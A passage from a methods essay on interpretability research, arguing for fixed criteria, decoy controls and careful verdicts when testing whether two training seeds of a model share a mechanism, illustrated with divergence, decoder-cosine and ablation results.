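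The plan should therefore cover everything that can affect the result: the alignment search, the test strings, the list of components, the controls, and the rule for combining thresholds. It also has to cover how to break ties in circuit comparisons, as Sheng and Fu found. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) recommends fixing the criteria before seeing any outputs and running negative controls through the whole analysis, including any steps that select results. If a researcher reports the best of 32 alignments for two seeds, the decoy should also get 32 attempts.

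Decoys can also show that a rule is too lenient before anyone relies on it. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) scored whether replies from language models contained a particular correct number, then repeated the scoring with false numbers 2% or 5% away from it. In one family of problems, an early scoring rule matched the correct number in 78 of 186 replies, but also matched one of the false numbers in 10. The final rule matched the correct number in 76 replies and a false one in at most 1. A researcher who tightens a rule until it rejects the decoys needs new decoys to measure how well the final version works.

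Near misses should count as failures, with the score reported alongside. McCann does this for seed 0, whose divergence was 1.74 times the limit, and doesn't loosen the limit to let it pass. But the label "near-miss" covers only failures, and a pass can be just as close. The pair of seeds 0 and 2 misses the behavioural limit by a factor of 1.9, and the pair of seeds 0 and 1 meets it by the same factor, so a different mix of test strings might reverse either result.

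### A verdict on seeds 0 and 1

The verdict on seeds 0 and 1 depends on which test a researcher chooses:

| Test | Result | Claim that the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural bar alone | pass: KL divergence of 5.28 × 10⁻⁵ | the models give nearly the same probabilities on strings like those tested |
| Decoder cosine alone | pass at late sites: at least 98% of features have a match above 0.5 | SAEs trained on the two models have similar decoder columns at those sites |
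| Full battery | fail: weight error of 0.279 and correlation of 0.694 | the pair, as aligned by this search, doesn't meet the criteria |

Passing the behavioural bar alone doesn't show that the seeds solve the task in the same way, because a model that counted opening and closing brackets separately could also pass. The decoder-cosine result is even weaker evidence. It may reflect the SAEs' initial weights or the output weights that the two seeds share, and McCann didn't test the measure on a decoy.

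The full battery gives the strictest verdict, but failing it doesn't show that the mechanisms differ. To show that, we would need evidence that the battery accepts pairs that do share a mechanism, and McCann reports no such pair. The weight error might come from a search that missed the right rotation, and the low correlation from one wrongly paired head. On the present evidence, the verdict for seeds 0 and 1 should be that a shared mechanism is "not established".

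Testing a scrambled copy of seed 0 would be the easiest way to make progress. If the copy failed, the weight and ablation results for all four pairs would be uninformative until someone repaired the search. If it passed, there would be stronger evidence of a real difference between the seeds, and the next step would be to score a lightly retrained copy and the two-count decoy. If the retrained copy then had an ablation correlation of 0.97 and the decoy had one of 0.65, the threshold of 0.99 would be too strict. Seed 1's score of 0.694 would be much closer to the score of the decoy, which is known to use a different algorithm, than to that of the retrained copy.
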